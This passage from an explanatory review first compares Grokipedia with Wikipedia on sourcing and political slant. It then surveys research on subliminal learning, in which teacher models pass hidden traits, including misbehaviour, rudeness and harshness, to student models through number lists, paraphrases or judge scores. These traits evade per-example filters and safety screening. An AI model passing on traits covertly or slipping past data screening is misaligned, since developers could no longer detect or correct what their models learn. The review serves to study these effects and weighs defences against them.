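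In *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, Tuquero (2025) reported for PolitiFact that Grokipedia often removed context and that its new material was often unsupported or misleading. For example, its article on the singer Feist was largely copied from Wikipedia, with an added line that her father had died in May 2021. That may be true, but the source cited was a list of songs published in 2017, which could not support it. PolitiFact also wrongly said that Grokipedia had made an error about the Nobel Prize ceremony, and later withdrew the statement.

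### Sources and political slant

Readers can check a new claim against its source, so the choice of sources affects how easily they can find errors. At launch, 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations were to sources that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 2.9% of Wikipedia's own. That standard favours Wikipedia, but separate ratings of news sites gave a similar result. Neither list covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

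Grokipedia has changed since then. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) compared 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles, and has since been updated with articles collected in September 2026. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 34.0. The share of citations to academic work was about 2.7 times as large in Wikipedia, while the share to user-generated material, such as social media posts, was 4.9 times as large in Grokipedia. The researchers did not check whether the citations supported the text.

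*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) measured political slant by having Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek rate articles on 1,394 politicians. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased for or against their subject, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Each model's ratings showed more bias in Grokipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's. Grokipedia was particularly favourable to politicians on the economic right and less favourable to socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured.

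Grok's verdict is notable because models often rate their own text more highly. But agreement among the four judges is weaker evidence than it appears, since models can share political leanings as well as factual errors. The judges also applied the neutral rating very differently, with Claude giving it to 25% of articles and DeepSeek to 87%. The prompt used a definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's policy, though removing it left 86% of the ratings in a test sample unchanged.

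### Has Grok trained on the rewritten text?

xAI has not disclosed Grok's training data, as Mehdizadeh and colleagues note. Musk announced a plan to retrain Grok on corrected text, and Grokipedia is a public example of such text, but neither fact establishes that xAI trained a model on it. Nor is there a published comparison of students trained on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, which would test whether the changes help or harm a model.

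Grok's earlier output can become its source material even without retraining. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia cited users' publicly shared conversations with Grok 1,050 times. In one conversation, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok's answer ended with a warning that some of the material was speculative. Grokipedia then cited that conversation for a claim near the start of its article on Verhofstadt. If xAI trained Grok on the article, Grok would learn from a claim whose cited evidence was its own earlier answer.

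## Experiments on traits that pass through rewriting

Comparing a rewrite with its source can reveal only changes to what the text states, such as a missing allergy or an invented date. The rewriter may also act as a teacher, passing its traits to a model trained on its text even when that text is accurate, complete and shows no sign of them. Engels and Nanda considered this effect, called subliminal learning, as a possible reason why filters fail.

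### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025. They gave a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) saying that it loved owls. They then had it continue lists of random numbers, discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In another experiment, a model trained to behave badly passed on its misbehaviour through numbers.

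*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the basic effect but found that it varied widely by trait and model. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. When the teacher's favourite animal was the dog, elephant or tiger, the student became less likely to name it. A Mistral model showed almost no effect with any trait.

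Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two teachers' lists of numbers apart, and it scored 0.53, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a preference can also pass through ordinary sentences when the teacher changes only the wording. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. Another model wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. The researchers used a system prompt to give the teacher a preference, such as a love of dolphins, and had it paraphrase each sentence 15 or 16 times. They told it to preserve the meaning and treat its own views as irrelevant.

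A second OpenAI model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal, which for dolphins included "ocean", "swim" and "fins". They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, then asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

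For dolphins and eagles, the researchers repeated the experiment with sentences that disparaged the animal, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table gives the share of answers that named the animal.

| Animal and sentences | Before training | Neutral teacher | Animal-loving teacher | Difference between teachers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, unrelated | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 |
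| Dolphin, disparaging | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 |
| Eagle, unrelated | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 |
| Eagle, disparaging | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 |
| Owl, unrelated | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 |
| Elephant, unrelated | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Wolf, unrelated | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 |

The effect was strong for dolphins and eagles and weak for elephants and wolves. It was not statistically significant for owls, although the preference for owls had risen 48 points with number lists. How strongly a preference passes through may therefore depend on the kind of data.

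Disparaging sentences passed on the teacher's preference about as well as unrelated ones. Gisler and colleagues note that a model can paraphrase an insult without agreeing with it. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the insults did not make students like the animals any less. The result might have been different if the teacher had been asked for its own opinions.

### The neutral teacher and the second judge

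The sentences, the filter or the fine-tuning could also have changed the student's preferences. To measure this, the researchers trained another student on paraphrases by the same model without the animal-loving prompt. This control student also chose eagles more often after training on unrelated sentences. Without it, the researchers would have attributed a rise of 16.5 points to the eagle-loving teacher instead of 11.1.

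The researchers also checked whether the first judge had accepted paraphrases that changed the meaning. They had a newer OpenAI model rescore samples from the dolphin and eagle experiments, and it rejected only 1.1% to 2.1% of the paraphrases the first judge had accepted. For the disparaging sentences, they told it to look for insults that the teacher had softened or reversed. They then read the rejected paraphrases and found seven such cases from the dolphin-loving teacher (0.3% of its accepted samples) and two from the eagle-loving one (0.1%). In one, the original said that ecosystems would benefit from reallocating dolphin budgets, while the paraphrase recommended redirecting money towards dolphins.

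The teacher and both judges in this check were OpenAI models, so all three might have overlooked the same slight change in tone, and people did not validate the accepted paraphrases. In its paraphrases of unrelated sentences, the dolphin-loving teacher used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. Some differences like this will arise by chance among thousands of words, and these few are unlikely to explain a 19-point rise, but the experiment cannot completely rule out differences in meaning.

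### How unrelated text can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* based on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts these numbers in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes some outputs slightly more likely, even when the model is writing about something else. A student model trained on those outputs can reproduce them more accurately if it acquires a similar shift, which then also affects its answers about animals.

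When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was generating data, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Adding the shift to a teacher without an animal-loving prompt produced the effect. The researchers found the same mechanism in paraphrased text.

This also explains why the effect occurs mainly between copies of the same model. Different models represent the same concept differently, so the small changes that a trait makes to one model's output do not push another model towards that trait.

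A critic that reads one example at a time is unlikely to catch this. If each paraphrase is accurate, no single example contains a fault to report, and the trait comes from slight tendencies spread across thousands of examples.

### Traits carried by a judge's scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trait can pass from one model to a student that never sees any of that model's text. Their student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, eight attempts at a time. The judge was a copy of the same model that the researchers had made to prefer a certain animal. It scored each attempt by the probability it assigned to the list. Reinforcement learning then made the student more likely to write lists like the high-scoring ones. The rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

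This kind of training can change a student's preferences for many unrelated reasons, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started out identical, but one had a judge that preferred sloths, for example, and the other a judge that preferred lemurs. Let *B* be the logarithm of the probability a student gives to "sloth" minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to "lemur", averaged over 40 test items. The measure of transfer is

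*S* = ½ × (change in *B* with the sloth judge − change in *B* with the lemur judge)

Changes that affect both students equally cancel out. A positive *S* means the students' preferences moved apart in the direction of their judges' preferences.

The experiment tested every combination of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, for a total of 48. Two combinations were unusable because the students' lists broke the rules too often. Transfer was statistically clear in 17 of the remaining 46, always in the direction of the judge's preference. Six of those 17 used only numbers. In the other 29, transfer may have been absent or too small to detect.

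Kim and Choi traced the signal to trivial features of the lists. Judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of numbers favoured either larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. Telling a judge that it hated the animal left most of these number preferences unchanged, which suggests they came largely from the mention of the animal.

To test whether the scores caused the transfer, the researchers repeated two of the experiments using only the part of the score that both judges shared. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

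### Small effects and almost unchanged choices

In the 17 clear cases, *S* ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08. The ratio between the two names' probabilities differs between the students by a factor of e^(2*S*), so the ratios differ by about 2% to 18%. If "sloth" and "lemur" were equally likely for the student with the lemur judge, an *S* of 0.035 would put the other student's odds at only about 52 to 48 in favour of "sloth".

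Such small shifts rarely changed the students' answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 cells and found that the choice of animal shifted in two, by less than one percentage point. Neither shift was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, and one was in a cell without clear transfer on the main measure.

The training lasted only 80 steps, so these figures do not predict the effect of a longer run. The scoring method also differs from having a judge mark each answer out of ten. Such marks would contain less detail, but transfer might still occur, because replacing the scores with rankings made no detectable difference in the two cells where the researchers tried it.

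### Judges that prefer rude or harsh answers

Kim and Choi also tested less desirable traits. They paired judges told that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive with judges told that they loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. The experiment had 12 cells, each with 40 pairs of students.

By the end of training, transfer was clear in six cells, but in two of them it went against the judge's preference. The largest effect was in a Qwen student whose judge preferred harsh answers, and this student came to describe its own manner as harsher. Rudeness also appeared in another Qwen student's answers about itself during training, but by the end transfer on the main measure was no longer statistically clear. Where the students' implied choices moved in the judge's direction, they moved by at most one percentage point.

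These results show that scores on meaningless lists can affect more than students' preferences for animals. The tests covered only how the students described themselves, so they do not show that the students became rude to users. Because of the reversals, a developer could not assume that a polite judge would produce a more polite student.

### Judges from another model family

There was no clear transfer in any of the 46 cells when the judge came from the other model family, or in any of 16 tests with larger judges, some from the student's own family. These judges' preferred animal also affected how they scored the lists, but they did not favour the lists that would have moved the student towards that animal.

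Kim and Choi used only eight pairs of students per cell to compare judges from different families. Every clear result in the main experiment came from at least 16 pairs, so they could have missed a weak effect here. But when they combined the cells, transfer was clearly stronger from a judge based on the student's own model than from a judge of the other family.

### When one model drafts, rewrites and learns

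When one model drafts, rewrites and then learns from the result, as Claude did in the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the rewriter and student are alike in the way that most favours the transfer of traits. But if they are identical and work under the same instructions, the student gains no new trait, because it already has all of the rewriter's traits. Transfer matters when the two differ, for example because the rewriter has had extra training or because its instructions change its behaviour. Transfer could pass on a desirable trait as easily as an undesirable one.

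Adding another copy of the model as a judge does not solve the problem, since its scores may also carry a trait. If a developer uses these scores to train the student, the trait could pass through either the rewritten text or the scores.

A trait can weaken as it passes through repeated rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, then produced ten further generations, each by training a fresh copy of the original model on number lists from the previous generation. The first teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the next generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did. The researchers had picked two of the three starting teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so the trait may typically fade faster. The experiment did not test a model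 that keeps training on its own output without restarting from the original.

### How far the results apply

Most of these experiments used small models, harmless traits and copies of the same model. Many also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), subliminal learning disappeared when the researchers trained all of a model's parameters. Blank and colleagues also found it only with LoRA-style training. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether the paraphrase result depends on LoRA.

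The student's system prompt can also make a large difference. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. When the test used the same system prompt as the training, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers. With the same training settings, the rate was 19.9% under a different prompt and 12.9% with no prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that rephrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the transfer of traits. Real training data often come from many sources, so transfer may be weaker in practice than in experiments with a single teacher. But a developer who has one model rewrite an entire dataset loses some of that protection.

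The paraphrase student received each original sentence as a prompt and learned to produce the new wording. Pretraining on rewritten pages without their originals is a different setup, so the 19-point rise does not estimate its effect.

### Recording which model wrote the data

Anthropic researchers Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

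Gisler and colleagues suggest two safeguards that do not rely on finding the trait in the text. Developers can keep records of which model produced each piece of data, and they can test that model directly for unwanted traits. For example, asking a teacher model for its favourite animal may readily reveal a preference for dolphins, even if its paraphrases show no sign of one.

A record of which model wrote the training text would also have to include the system prompt, and a test would have to use that prompt, because the neutral and dolphin-loving teachers were the same model with different prompts. Records should also list any model whose scores affected the training. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the student wrote all of its own training text, so a record of which model wrote it would have left out the judge.

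Testing a model directly for a trait can also miss it. The tenth-generation students trained by Vo and colleagues never mentioned owls when the usual system prompt was removed, but their activations still showed a shift like that of the original owl-loving teachers. Adding a student's shift to the untrained model made that model mention owls, even without the system prompt. The researchers could look for the shift because they already knew about the preference, but a developer looking for an unknown trait would not have that knowledge. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test for only the original trait can miss the effect.

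Kim and Choi propose checking a judge before training by measuring whether a named trait changes its scores and whether those changes would push the student towards the trait. In the tests of rudeness, harshness and persuasiveness, these measurements identified the three cells with no transfer and predicted the initial direction in the other nine. They did not predict the later reversals, and the developer can only check for traits they have already thought of.

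More direct defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer of traits without making the student worse at its task. The researchers also found that animal preferences passed to students in all eight new tasks they tried.

A rewriter from another model family may help more against hidden traits than it did against shared factual errors, but it is not a complete safeguard. Gisler and colleagues cite an experiment in which a trait passed between different models through natural-language answers, though filtering had left some associations with the trait in the text.
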